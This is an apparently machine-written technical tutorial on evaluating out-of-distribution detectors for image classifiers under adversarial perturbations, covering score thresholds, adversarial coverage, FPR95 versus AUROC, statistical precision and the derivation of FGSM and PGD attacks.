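# Testing out-of-distribution detectors against adversarial perturbations of increasing strength

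## Detectors, coverage and adversarial perturbations

An out-of-distribution detector is used to decide whether a classifier should answer. A classifier learns from a fixed collection of examples, and its designers usually assume that later inputs will resemble them. When an input doesn't, as often happens in use, the classifier still returns one of the classes it knows, sometimes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this problem and its overlap with deliberate attacks, gives the example of a driving system that should alert the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike its training data. The detector supplies the signal for that handover, but a small deliberate change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can suppress it. Testing a detector against these perturbations means measuring how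 often they succeed and how quickly their success rate rises as they get larger.

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images is given a picture of a shoe in the same format. Any digit would be a wrong answer. The detector gives the picture a low score, so the system abstains, returning no digit and perhaps passing the picture to a person. Someone then brightens some pixels and darkens others, so faintly that a person still sees the same shoe, but the score rises and the system reports a seven.

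Researchers run this experiment with two public collections, MNIST for the digits and Fashion-MNIST for the clothing. In *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) proposed a defence for one kind of detector and measured the undefended version for comparison. The undefended detector let through only 2.52% of the unaltered clothing pictures, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test without attacks, but it let through 52.21% once an attack had altered them.

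The digits in this case are in-distribution (ID) inputs, the kind the classifier learned from. The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and it remains one after the perturbation.

### From output to score to decision

A detector works in two steps. It first reduces whatever the network computes for an input $x$ to a single number, the OOD score $s(x)$. It then compares the score with a fixed threshold $\tau$. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use the common convention: the system accepts the input if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and treats it as OOD otherwise. A higher score therefore means "more like the training data", despite the name. (Some papers turn the sign round, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers.)

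The threshold is normally set using clean ID data, for instance at the score that 95% of held-out digits reach. Raising it rejects more shoes but also more digits. If the two groups' scores overlap, any threshold will accept some shoes or reject some digits.

One of the oldest and simplest scores is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

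$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}, \qquad s(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

The score is the probability of the most likely class. The probabilities must add up to one even when every class is a poor fit, so a network trained on digits can assign a high probability of "seven" to an image of a shoe only because the other digits fit worse.

Evidential networks try to record how much support there is for any class at all. In the version that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced, the network's outputs set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. For each class the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, and then

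$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the Dirichlet parameters, $S$ is the strength of the distribution and $u$ is the uncertainty. With no evidence for any class, every $\alpha_k$ equals 1, $S$ equals $K$, and $u$ takes its largest value, 1. As evidence accumulates, $S$ grows and $u$ shrinks towards zero. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$. A detector can use the total evidence $S - K$, $S$ itself, or $-u$ as its score. For a fixed number of classes, all three rank inputs in the same order, so they lead to the same decisions when their thresholds match.

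Suppose a small network knows only the digits 1, 2 and 7. The table gives invented raw outputs for a genuine seven, for the shoe, and for the shoe after a perturbation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the evidence is the raw output itself, with any negative value replaced by zero. (Softmax and evidential networks learn by different rules and would not share raw outputs in practice.)

| Input | Raw outputs for 1, 2, 7 | Maximum softmax probability | $\alpha$ | $S$ | Total evidence | $u$ |
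|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine seven | 0, 1, 9 | 0.9995 | 1, 2, 10 | 13 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Shoe | 0, 1, 2 | 0.665 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Perturbed shoe | 0, 1, 7 | 0.997 | 1, 2, 8 | 11 | 8 | 0.27 |

For the unperturbed shoe, the exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107, so the softmax score is 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. The evidential calculation gives $S = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6$ and $u = 3/6$. With a threshold of 0.95 on the softmax score, or of 6 on the total evidence, the system accepts the seven and the perturbed shoe but abstains on the unperturbed shoe.

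One score can change without the other. Adding 10 to each of the shoe's raw outputs gives 10, 11 and 12. The maximum softmax probability stays at 0.665, because softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, but the total evidence rises from 3 to 33. A perturbation with that effect would completely fool the evidential detector without changing the softmax detector's score. An attack therefore has to target the score the detector uses, and a failed attack on some other quantity is poor evidence of robustness.

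### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Some unfamiliar inputs are much closer to the training data than others. Karunanayake and colleagues divide them by how close the unseen class is to a class the network knows. Stoica and colleagues instead follow OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detectors, in which near-OOD data differs from the training data mainly in meaning and far-OOD data also differs in the look or source of the images. For the digit reader, handwritten letters are near-OOD because they have the same strokes on the same background, and the shoe is far-OOD.

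A collection is ID or OOD only relative to another collection, so the same collection can be either. MNIST digits are ID data for a digit classifier, but Stoica and colleagues use them as far-OOD data for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their near-OOD data come from two other collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

A test needs both near-OOD and far-OOD data, with a separate result for each, because far-OOD inputs are typically but not always easier to detect. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, where 50% is chance. On unattacked images, the detector that Stoica and colleagues propose reached an AUROC of 84.09% against CIFAR-100, but only 78.80% against photographs of house numbers, which are nominally far-OOD.

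### What coverage means here

Coverage is the share of a set of inputs that the system accepts rather than abstains on. It should be high on clean digits, since every abstention there loses a useful answer, and close to zero on clothing. Adversarial coverage is the same share for attacked inputs, and should also be close to zero when those inputs are pictures of clothing. In the results of Barker and colleagues, the undefended evidential network had an ID coverage of 96.61%, and its coverage on clothing rose from 2.52% before the attack to 52.21% after it.

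"Coverage" has two other meanings in neighbouring literatures, and both appear with the same data sets. In software-style testing of neural networks, neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units that a set of test inputs activates beyond some level. *DeepKnowledge* (2024), a study of how to choose test inputs, sets that level at 0.7. It also uses MNIST as ID data, Fashion-MNIST as OOD data, and adversarial examples, but its "coverage" and "threshold" are unrelated to abstaining. High neuron coverage means that the tests activated much of the network, not that the detector accepted many or few OOD images.

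The other meaning of coverage comes from conformal prediction, the setting of *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020). A conformal method returns a set of labels for each input rather than one, and its coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. The user picks a target, such as 90%, and the method is designed to meet it. This kind of coverage can't measure how well a detector handles the shoe, because no set of digits contains the right label and the shoe counts as uncovered whatever the detector does.

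### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an input $x$ to produce $x' = x + \delta$. The change must satisfy $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, where the limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation size. Without this limit the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a shoe with a picture of a seven.

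The familiar kind of attack targets the classifier, making it misread a 3 as an 8. Karunanayake and colleagues separate this from attacks on the detector, in which the attacker tries to change whether the system accepts an input or abstains. A score-raising attack makes an OOD input, such as the shoe, look familiar, so the system accepts a wrong answer. A score-lowering attack makes an ID input look unfamiliar, so the system withholds a correct answer. Stoica and colleagues call these attacks PGD-max and PGD-min, after the algorithm used to produce them. A detector that resists one may be weak against the other.

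Norms are the usual way to measure how small a change is. The examples below use an image with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, whose values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

- The **L-infinity norm** is the largest change to any one value. With a limit of 0.1, an attacker may shift all 784 pixels at once, each by at most a tenth of the range from black to white.
- The **L2 norm** is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning a single black pixel white has length 1, and so does shifting every pixel by 1/28, or about 0.036.
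- The **L0 norm** is the number of values changed, however large each change is. Setting 39 pixels to pure black or white, where each had some other value before, has an L0 size of 39, about 5% of the image. (Mathematicians would object that L0 isn't strictly a norm. The name has stuck.)

An $\epsilon$ is therefore meaningless without its norm. A size of 1.0 in L2 is a modest change to a digit image, while 1.0 in L-infinity lets the attacker turn it into any other image. L-infinity sizes are often written as fractions of 255, because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

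Three attacks cover a useful range of methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to find which direction to move each pixel to change the score, then moves every pixel in a single step of the maximum allowed size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed set of perturbations after each one, which makes it slower but usually much stronger. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white. It uses no gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses in a detector whose gradients are useless to FGSM and PGD.

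### Why one size is not enough

Results from Stoica and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest that reporting a detector's AUROC at a single $\epsilon$ can be misleading. The detectors they attacked with L-infinity PGD include PRO-fDBD, which estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries and perturbs the input itself to measure how far confidence falls. Under the score-raising attack, its AUROC was 74.88% at 2/255, 47.59% at 4/255 and 19.62% at 8/255. The last figure is far worse than chance and means that the attacked OOD image scored as more in-distribution than the ID image in about four random pairs out of five.

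With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, PRO-fDBD already accepted 61.83% of the attacked OOD images at 2/255, and all the other detectors in the comparison accepted more than half. If testing had stopped at that strength, PRO-fDBD would have seemed weakened but still effective when judged by AUROC. AUROC compares whole groups of scores, so it can look respectable even when a detector accepts most attacked OOD images at a working threshold.

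The ranking of detectors can also change with perturbation strength, so the choice between them can depend on which strength is considered. Stoica and colleagues' own method, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of each input and combines the median score with a measure of their spread. Under the score-lowering attack, PRO-fDBD beat the matching version of ROSS at 2/255, 82.65% to 80.98%. ROSS led by about two points at 4/255 and by five at 8/255, 59.10% to 54.11%. ROSS's results may be inflated, because the attack took its gradients from the underlying score and may have been weaker against the full ROSS procedure than an attack designed for it.

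What a test should produce, then, is a curve of adversarial coverage against perturbation size, starting from zero, where there is no attack. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the ID and OOD data, set the threshold on clean ID inputs, and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Decide which inputs to attack and which outcome counts as a failure, and measure coverage before any attack.
3. Run the gradient-based attacks against the detector's own score, and then salt-and-pepper noise.
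4. Repeat each attack at increasing sizes, with the norm stated, and plot the coverage.
5. Where coverage stays low, check whether the attack was too weak before crediting the detector.
6. If the detector includes a defence, try it against kinds of attack that its designers did not use to tune it.

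## Deciding what counts as a failure, and measuring it

The goal of an attack should depend on what an attacker could gain. When a classifier and a detector work together, a small perturbation can do harm by getting an OOD input accepted, an ID input rejected, or an ID input misclassified without making the system abstain. Each of these failures needs its own attack and measurement, so a tester has to choose among them before running any attacks.

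### Three kinds of failure

In the formulas below, $B(\epsilon)$ is the set of perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$ that keep every pixel within its valid range.

A *false acceptance* is the aim of a score-raising attack on an OOD input:

$$\max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} s(x+\delta), \qquad \text{success if } s(x+\delta) \geq \tau.$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a road-sign recognition system that is shown a mailbox. If a perturbation gets the mailbox past the detector, the classifier must assign it to a class it was trained on, such as stop signs, and the system takes the wrong action. Someone who writes a new kind of malware would want the detector to fail in the same way, since the program resembles nothing in the training data and the detector may therefore be the only obstacle.

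A *false rejection* is the aim of a score-lowering attack on an ID input:

$$\min_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} s(x+\delta), \qquad \text{success if } s(x+\delta) < \tau.$$

In the road-sign example, the detector now rejects a real stop sign and the system doesn't act on it. Attackers would want this failure if they aimed to sabotage the system or overwhelm the people who handle its abstentions.

An *undetected misclassification* also starts from an ID input, this time one whose true class is $y$. The attacker needs a wrong answer and an accepted one from the same perturbation:

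$$\max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y) \;\text{ subject to }\; s(x+\delta) \geq \tau, \qquad \text{success if the predicted class is not } y.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss, which increases as the classifier's probability for the true class falls. Someone who alters a handwritten cheque so that a 1 reads as a 7 wants this failure. If the classifier abstained, the fraud would fail, because the cheque would go to a person who would read it correctly.

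Earlier work concentrated on false acceptance, and Chen and colleagues claimed to be the first to attack ID inputs to make a detector reject them. They combined the two attacks on the detector in one measure, the robust detection error:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr_{\text{ID}}\big[\text{some } \delta \in B(\epsilon) \text{ gives } s(x+\delta) < \tau\big] + \Pr_{\text{OOD}}\big[\text{some } \delta \in B(\epsilon) \text{ gives } s(x+\delta) \geq \tau\big]\Big).$$

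The first probability is the rate of false rejection and the second is the rate of false acceptance. Their average is convenient for ranking methods but hard to interpret. A detector that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both have an average error of 50%, though the first gives the classifier no protection and the second makes it useless. The average also leaves out undetected misclassifications. It is better to report the rates separately.

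### Fooling the classifier and fooling the detector

As Karunanayake and colleagues explain, a gradient-based attack on a detector follows the gradient of the OOD score with respect to the input, whereas an attack on the classifier follows the gradient of the loss. Most off-the-shelf attack code raises the classifier's loss, which doesn't make sense for OOD inputs because the loss needs a true class, and an image of a shoe, for example, has none if the classifier was trained on digits.

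For scores based on softmax, Chen and colleagues' attack optimized a close substitute for the score, without using the image's true class. On OOD images, it reduced the entropy of the class probabilities, which concentrates them on one class and so raises the maximum. On ID images, it made the probabilities more equal, which lowers the maximum.

On ID inputs the loss and the score are related, but they don't have to change together. The table illustrates this with the small network from the previous section, which has classes only for the digits 1, 2 and 7, and a threshold of 0.95 on the maximum softmax probability. It shows invented outputs for a genuine 7 under different perturbations.

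| Raw outputs for 1, 2, 7 | Predicted digit | Loss | Softmax score | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9 (unperturbed) | 7 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Answers correctly |
| 0, 1, 3 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.844 | Abstains |
| 0, 4, 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.721 | Abstains |
| 0, 9, 1 | 2 | 8.00 | 0.9995 | Answers wrongly |

The loss rises with each row of the table, while the score falls and then returns to its starting value. A mild attack on the loss makes the system abstain, but a stronger one moves the image so far into the wrong class that the detector doesn't flag it. An attacker who wanted only a false rejection would stop at the second row, where the predicted digit hasn't changed and testing the classifier alone would show no harm.

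Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence that real detectors behave this way. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, they tested whether the uncertainty estimates of Dirichlet-based models, the family that includes evidential networks, could separate correct from incorrect predictions, reveal adversarial examples, and distinguish ID from OOD data. None of these uses was robust under attack.

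The 2020 preprint of the same paper, by Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, gives results for four models and treats attacks on the label separately from attacks on the uncertainty. It measures how well a model's uncertainty separates attacked from clean images, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 50% for guessing when the two groups are the same size. After attacks on the label of CIFAR-10 images, the evidential network scored at most 48.4%. PostNet, another of the models, scored 66.9% at a small attack radius of 0.2 but only 31.2% at 4.0, which suggests that it assigned lower uncertainty to the strongly attacked images than to the clean ones, as in the last row of the table.

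Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimate itself. They measured uncertainty by differential entropy, which is larger when the Dirichlet distribution is more spread out, and tested how well it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They attacked only the ID images in one run and only the OOD images in the other. The evidential network scored 80.3% without an attack. At a radius of 0.1, its score fell to 62.4% when they attacked the ID images and 58.2% when they attacked the OOD images. At 0.5, the scores were 21.7% and 34.6%.

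The direction of attack a detector resists can depend on its design. Stoica and colleagues found a one-sided defence in PRO, the method behind PRO-fDBD, and in ODIN, which perturbs inputs to raise the classifier's confidence rather than lower it.

The published 2021 version also includes tests of defences. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, had a minor effect. Median smoothing helped significantly, and Stoica and colleagues built on it in 2026 with ROSS.

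### Should a detector flag a perturbed ID input?

Researchers disagree about how a detector should treat a slightly perturbed ID image. Chen and colleagues hold that it remains ID because they consider only perturbations too small to change what the image shows. A stop sign with invisible noise is still a stop sign, so the detector should accept it. If the classifier then mislabels the image, that counts as the classifier's failure.

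Others want the detector to flag every adversarial example. Karunanayake and colleagues describe work that uses one method to detect both OOD and adversarial inputs, and they argue that a single defence is simpler to build, secure and maintain than two. A deliberate perturbation is also evidence of an attacker, which an operator may want to know about even if the attempt failed.

Under the survey's definition of robust OOD detection, the detector must accept $x+\delta$ for every ID input $x$ and every allowed $\delta$. A detector that flags all adversarial examples must reject many of these points, so it cannot meet this definition. It also needs a decision boundary extremely close to each clean image, and ordinary camera noise could easily push an image across it.

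Chen and colleagues attacked the *classifier* on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an L-infinity limit of 1/255, and measured what share of the resulting images each of nine detectors rejected at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The detectors rejected between 4.02% and 12.95% on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8.08% on CIFAR-100. The researchers concluded that such images are closer to ID than to OOD.

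A threshold of that kind already rejects 5% of clean ID images, so the attack barely changed the rejection rates of most detectors. The softmax score on CIFAR-100 rejected only 0.06% of attacked images, far below 5%, which again suggests that attacking the label had made images look more familiar. But the experiment doesn't show what detectors *should* do. If the goal is to flag every adversarial example, the same results amount to miss rates of 87% to almost 100%.

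What the experiment does allow is a comparison of the metrics that follow from each view. Chen and colleagues also reported how often each classifier remained correct under an attack with the same limit and number of steps. On CIFAR-10 the standard classifier was right on 25.38% of the attacked images, and a classifier trained with their own method, ALOE, on 84.02%. ALOE trains the network on perturbed images of both kinds, ID and OOD. Combining these figures with the rejection rates gives bounds on undetected misclassification:

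| CIFAR-10, classifier attacked at 1/255 | Standard training, softmax score | ALOE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images rejected | 10.75% | 8.85% |
| Attacked images accepted | 89.25% | 91.15% |
| Attacked images misclassified | 74.62% | 15.98% |
| Accepted *and* misclassified | at least 63.87% | at most 15.98% |

(The lower bound in the last row assumes that every rejected image was also a misclassified one. The upper bound assumes that no misclassified image was rejected.)

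If every accepted adversarial example counts as a failure, the standard system looks slightly better than the ALOE network, with a failure rate of 89.25% against 91.15%. If only accepted wrong answers count, the standard system is at least four times worse. The difference comes from images that the ALOE network accepted and still classified correctly, which make up at least 75% of the total. The attack did no harm in those cases, so counting them as failures would penalise a classifier for being robust, and the penalty would grow as the classifier improved.

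For a tester, then, there are three sensible measurements on perturbed ID inputs, depending on the purpose:

- If the concern is lost service, run a score-lowering attack and report the share of ID inputs that the system still accepts. Higher is better.
- If the concern is wrong answers, attack the classifier and detector together and report the share of inputs that are both accepted and misclassified. Lower is better.
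- If the purpose really is to raise an alarm about attackers, report the share of adversarial examples rejected, alongside the share of clean ID inputs rejected at the same threshold. The second number shows how many of the alarms would have sounded anyway.

On a strict reading of Chen and colleagues, rejecting a misclassified image is a detector error, because the image is still ID. But for the system as a whole it is a good outcome, because it prevents a wrong answer. Measuring the share of accepted wrong answers avoids having to decide whether such a rejection is a failure.

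None of this dispute affects perturbed OOD inputs, which both sides want rejected.

### Adversarial coverage

For attacks on OOD inputs, the measurement is simple to define. Take $n$ OOD inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, run the attack on each at size $\epsilon$, and let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation it finds for input $i$. Adversarial coverage is the share of attacked inputs that score at or above the threshold:

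$$C(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s(x_i + \delta_i) \geq \tau \,\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the system accepts the attacked input and 0 if it abstains. $C(0)$ is the coverage before any attack.

The sum should include inputs that the system accepted before any attack. Leaving them out gives the attack's success rate among inputs that the detector originally rejected. That rate can be useful, but two detectors with different clean performance would then be tested on different sets of images.

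Finding the worst possible value at a given size would require checking every perturbation in $B(\epsilon)$, which is impossible in practice for images. An attack checks only some of them, so it gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, as Chen and colleagues point out for their own error measure. Results for PostNet in the preprint by Kopetzki and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. On Sensorless, a tabular data set, attacks on the OOD inputs cut its detection score from 74.5% to 32.1% at radius 0.5, but at radius 4.0 the score was 99.4%. The larger radius permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the true worst case can't have improved, and the attack must have missed perturbations that were still available. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute PostNet's better scores at large radii to its use of density, which would make inputs far from the training data easy to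 recognise.

### Setting the threshold and leaving it there

The formula's result depends on $\tau$, which the tester chooses using clean, held-out ID inputs. To accept 95% of 1,000 such inputs, the tester sorts their scores and sets $\tau$ to the 51st lowest, so that the system rejects 50 and accepts 950.

These inputs have to be held out from training because a network tends to be more confident on examples it was trained on. A threshold based on training scores would probably be too high, and the system would reject more than 5% of new digits. The same caution applies to any other data used to build the detector. ROSS, for example, contains a constant that Stoica and colleagues take from the 5th percentile of scores on held-out ID data, and it would be safer to set the final threshold with different images.

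The inputs have to be clean because that is what an operator has. Nobody running the digit reader knows in advance which attack will arrive, how large it will be, or whether there will be one. For the same reason the threshold has to stay fixed for the rest of the test. If the tester picks a new one for each attack size, the resulting curve describes a series of detectors, each adjusted with knowledge of the attack it faces. (Tuning a threshold on known attacks is a legitimate defence, but it then needs a test against attacks that played no part in the tuning.)

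Detection error, which Chen and colleagues define as the smallest error over all possible thresholds, can make a detector look much better than it is at a fixed threshold. In one test, they used the softmax score of a German traffic sign classifier and perturbed both ID and OOD images by up to 1/255. The detection error was 26.02%, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector also accepted 97.59% of OOD images. An operator would have needed a much stricter threshold to get the lower error, and could only have found it using the attacked images.

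Two detectors must also have the same ID coverage before their adversarial coverage can be compared. Otherwise a strict threshold can be mistaken for robustness. Suppose detector A accepts 96% of clean digits and 20% of attacked clothing, while detector B accepts 90% and 12%. B may be more robust, or it may only be stricter. If A's threshold is raised until it also accepts 90% of the digits, its adversarial coverage might fall to 15%, which is still worse than B's, or to 9%, which is better.

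Kopetzki and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their preprint. They used a technique that certifies decisions, guaranteeing that no perturbation within some radius will change them. They chose each model's threshold to maximise its accuracy at telling ID from OOD on validation data, which left the models with different balances between ID and OOD accuracy. At the lowest noise setting, and without robust training, PriorNet's decisions were correct and certified on 83.2% of ID images but only 3.7% of OOD images. For PostNet the figures were 23.6% and 99.3%. PostNet would seem far more robust if only OOD images were tested, and PriorNet would if only ID images were. Kopetzki and colleagues noted that whether a model performed well on ID or OOD images depended on the chosen threshold.

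The tester can often match the ID coverage afterwards without rerunning the attack. If the attack maximizes the score, the attacked inputs don't depend on $\tau$, so the tester can save their scores and recompute coverage for any threshold. An attack that stops as soon as the score crosses $\tau$ has to be rerun, because its saved scores all sit just above the old threshold and a slightly stricter one would appear to defeat the attack completely.

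### FPR95 and AUROC

With the threshold set this way, adversarial coverage is nearly the same thing as a standard measure, FPR95. The letters stand for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Here "positive" means "judged to be ID", so the true positive rate is ID coverage, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs accepted. Writing $\tau_{95}$ for the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs,

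$$\text{FPR95 on attacked OOD inputs} = C(\epsilon) \quad \text{with } \tau = \tau_{95}.$$

The equality can fail for two reasons. First, some papers treat OOD as the positive class, so a false positive is a rejected ID input. The preprint by Kopetzki and colleagues labels the classes this way, although it doesn't report FPR95. Second, the threshold depends on which ID inputs define the 95%. In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack also perturbed the ID images and lowered their scores, so the threshold that accepted 95% of them was presumably lower than one set on clean images. If they had frozen the threshold set on clean images, the system would have accepted fewer attacked OOD images and rejected more attacked ID images. Their 97.59% fairly summarizes how a detector performs when both ID and OOD images are attacked, but it isn't adversarial coverage at a frozen threshold.

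AUROC's main attraction is that it needs no threshold. Kopetzki and colleagues used area-under-the-curve measures in their attack experiments for this reason. But a deployed system does have a threshold, and at that threshold the failure that AUROC partly hid in PRO-fDBD can be total.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 ID inputs score 0.99, the other ten score between 0.2 and 0.4, and all 100 attacked OOD inputs score 0.5. A random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input 90% of the time, so AUROC is 90%. But to accept 95 of the ID inputs, the threshold has to be below 0.4, which means accepting all the attacked OOD inputs too. The ten low-scoring ID inputs get only a tenth of the weight in AUROC, but they determine the threshold at 95% ID coverage.

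Chen and colleagues tested a traffic-sign classifier that had undergone adversarial training on ID images only. Under an attack of 2/255, its AUROC was 89.92%, averaged over six OOD data sets, but its FPR95 was 92.17%.

AUROC is still worth reporting, particularly when nobody has yet decided how many ID inputs the system may reject, but it can't replace coverage at the threshold in use. If that threshold is uncertain, adversarial coverage at several levels of ID coverage, such as 90%, 95% and 99%, is more useful to an operator than a single average over all levels.

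### How precise is the result?

Suppose a tester sets the threshold so that it accepts 950 of 1,000 held-out digits, then attacks 1,000 clothing images, of which the system accepts 155. Adversarial coverage is 155/1,000 = 15.5%. If the 1,000 images are a random sample of the clothing images that might have been tested, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.155 \times 0.845}{1000}} \approx 0.011,$$

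or about 1.1 percentage points. Twice that on either side gives a rough 95% interval from 13.2% to 17.8%.

The measured ID acceptance rate also has sampling error. The threshold accepts exactly 95% of the digits used to set it, but the share accepted from 1,000 new digits would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points even if the true rate were exactly 95%. It makes sense to measure ID coverage again on a second set of digits and report that figure. Comparing two detectors on the same clothing images removes some of the noise, because the tester can look directly at the images that one accepts and the other rejects.

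This calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of images. It treats the trained network as fixed, but training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so training again gives a different network with similar accuracy and, quite possibly, different weaknesses. Testing more images doesn't average out this variation, because they all go through the same network. If that network happens to have a region where its evidence rises steeply, many of the attacks on the 1,000 images may exploit it.

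The effect can be large. In the tests by Barker and colleagues, the conflict-aware version of the evidential network averaged 15.51% adversarial coverage on clothing over ten independent runs, almost the same as in the example. The spread was ±6.09 points, more than five times the sampling error above. The undefended network averaged 52.21%, with a spread of ±9.49 points. If these spreads are standard deviations, the conflict-aware version's ten-run average is uncertain by about 1.9 points, and a single run could easily have produced 10% or 21%.

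Testing one trained network can show how robust that network is, which may be all an operator needs to know before deploying it. Showing that one *method* is more robust than another requires several training runs of each. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, with fixed random seeds, so their results don't show how much the figures vary between training runs. The large gaps they found, such as the one between 15.98% and 74.62% misclassified, are unlikely to come from chance differences in training. Small gaps, such as the one between rejection rates of 8.85% and 8.71% for two versions of ALOE, mean very little.

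### Counting the worst of several attacks

Running several attacks on the same detector gives several values of adversarial coverage. Averaging them would understate the detector's weakness, because an attacker can use whichever attack works, and adding a weak attack to the test would make the detector look better. The highest value is more accurate but can still be too low, since different attacks may succeed on different images.

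The right count goes input by input. An OOD input counts as accepted if *any* of the attacks gets it accepted. For attacks numbered 1 to $m$, with $\delta_i^{(a)}$ the perturbation that attack $a$ finds for input $i$,

$$C_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a = 1, \dots, m} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s(x_i + \delta_i^{(a)}) \geq \tau \,\big].$$

If $C_a$ is the coverage under attack $a$ alone, then

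$$\max_a C_a \;\leq\; C_{\text{worst}} \;\leq\; \sum_a C_a.$$

The left side holds because every input that gets through under the most successful single attack also counts towards the total. The right side holds because every input in the total got through under at least one attack, so the sum includes it at least once and may include it several times. (If the sum exceeds 100%, then 100% is the limit.)

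Suppose the system accepts 155 of 1,000 attacked clothing images under PGD, 90 under FGSM and 40 under salt-and-pepper noise. The worst-case count is the number of images accepted under at least one attack. It ranges from 155, if FGSM and the noise succeed only on images where PGD also succeeds, to 285, if no image is accepted under more than one attack. If FGSM and the noise together succeed on 25 images where PGD fails, the count is 180 and the coverage is 18.0%. The average of the three attacks' acceptance rates is only 9.5%.

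Calculating the exact figure requires a record of which images got through under which attack, because published percentages give only its lower and upper bounds. The list of attacks should include the unperturbed image, as an attack that does nothing, so that an image the system accepts anyway always counts as a failure. Adding an attack can raise the total but never lower it, so two detectors are comparable only if they were tested against the same attacks with the same limits. Where the attacks use different norms, each limit should be reported with the result, for example 1.0 in L2 for PGD and 39 changed pixels for the noise.

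The same count works for undetected misclassification, as long as a single perturbed image is both accepted and misclassified. If one attack changes the predicted digit but causes an abstention, and another leaves the image accepted with the right digit, neither has succeeded. Combining the two results would record a failure that never happened.

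## Running the gradient-based attacks

An attack on a detector searches the allowed perturbations for one that moves the score $s$ as far as possible. FGSM and PGD guide this search with the gradient of the score with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x s(x)$, which has one entry per pixel. If an entry is positive, brightening that pixel slightly would raise the score, and a larger entry means a steeper rise. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes all 784 entries for the picture of a shoe.

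Both attacks can raise or lower the detector's score. The sign $d$ is $+1$ when the attack raises the score of an OOD input and $-1$ when it lowers the score of an ID input.

### Why FGSM uses the sign

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM to raise a classifier's loss, and their argument works equally well for a detector's score. For a small enough change $\delta$, the score is roughly linear:

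$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Under an L-infinity limit, each $\delta_i$ can take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whatever happens to the other pixels. The most that pixel $i$ can add is $\epsilon |g_i|$, and it does so at $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up the pixels gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \sum_i g_i \delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

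Even a pixel with a tiny gradient should move by the full amount, because moving it doesn't limit how far the other pixels can move. The attack therefore uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size.

An L2 limit makes the pixels share a budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \leq \|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon \|g\|_2,$$

with equality when $\delta = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$. The best change now follows the gradient itself and spends most of the budget on the pixels that matter most.

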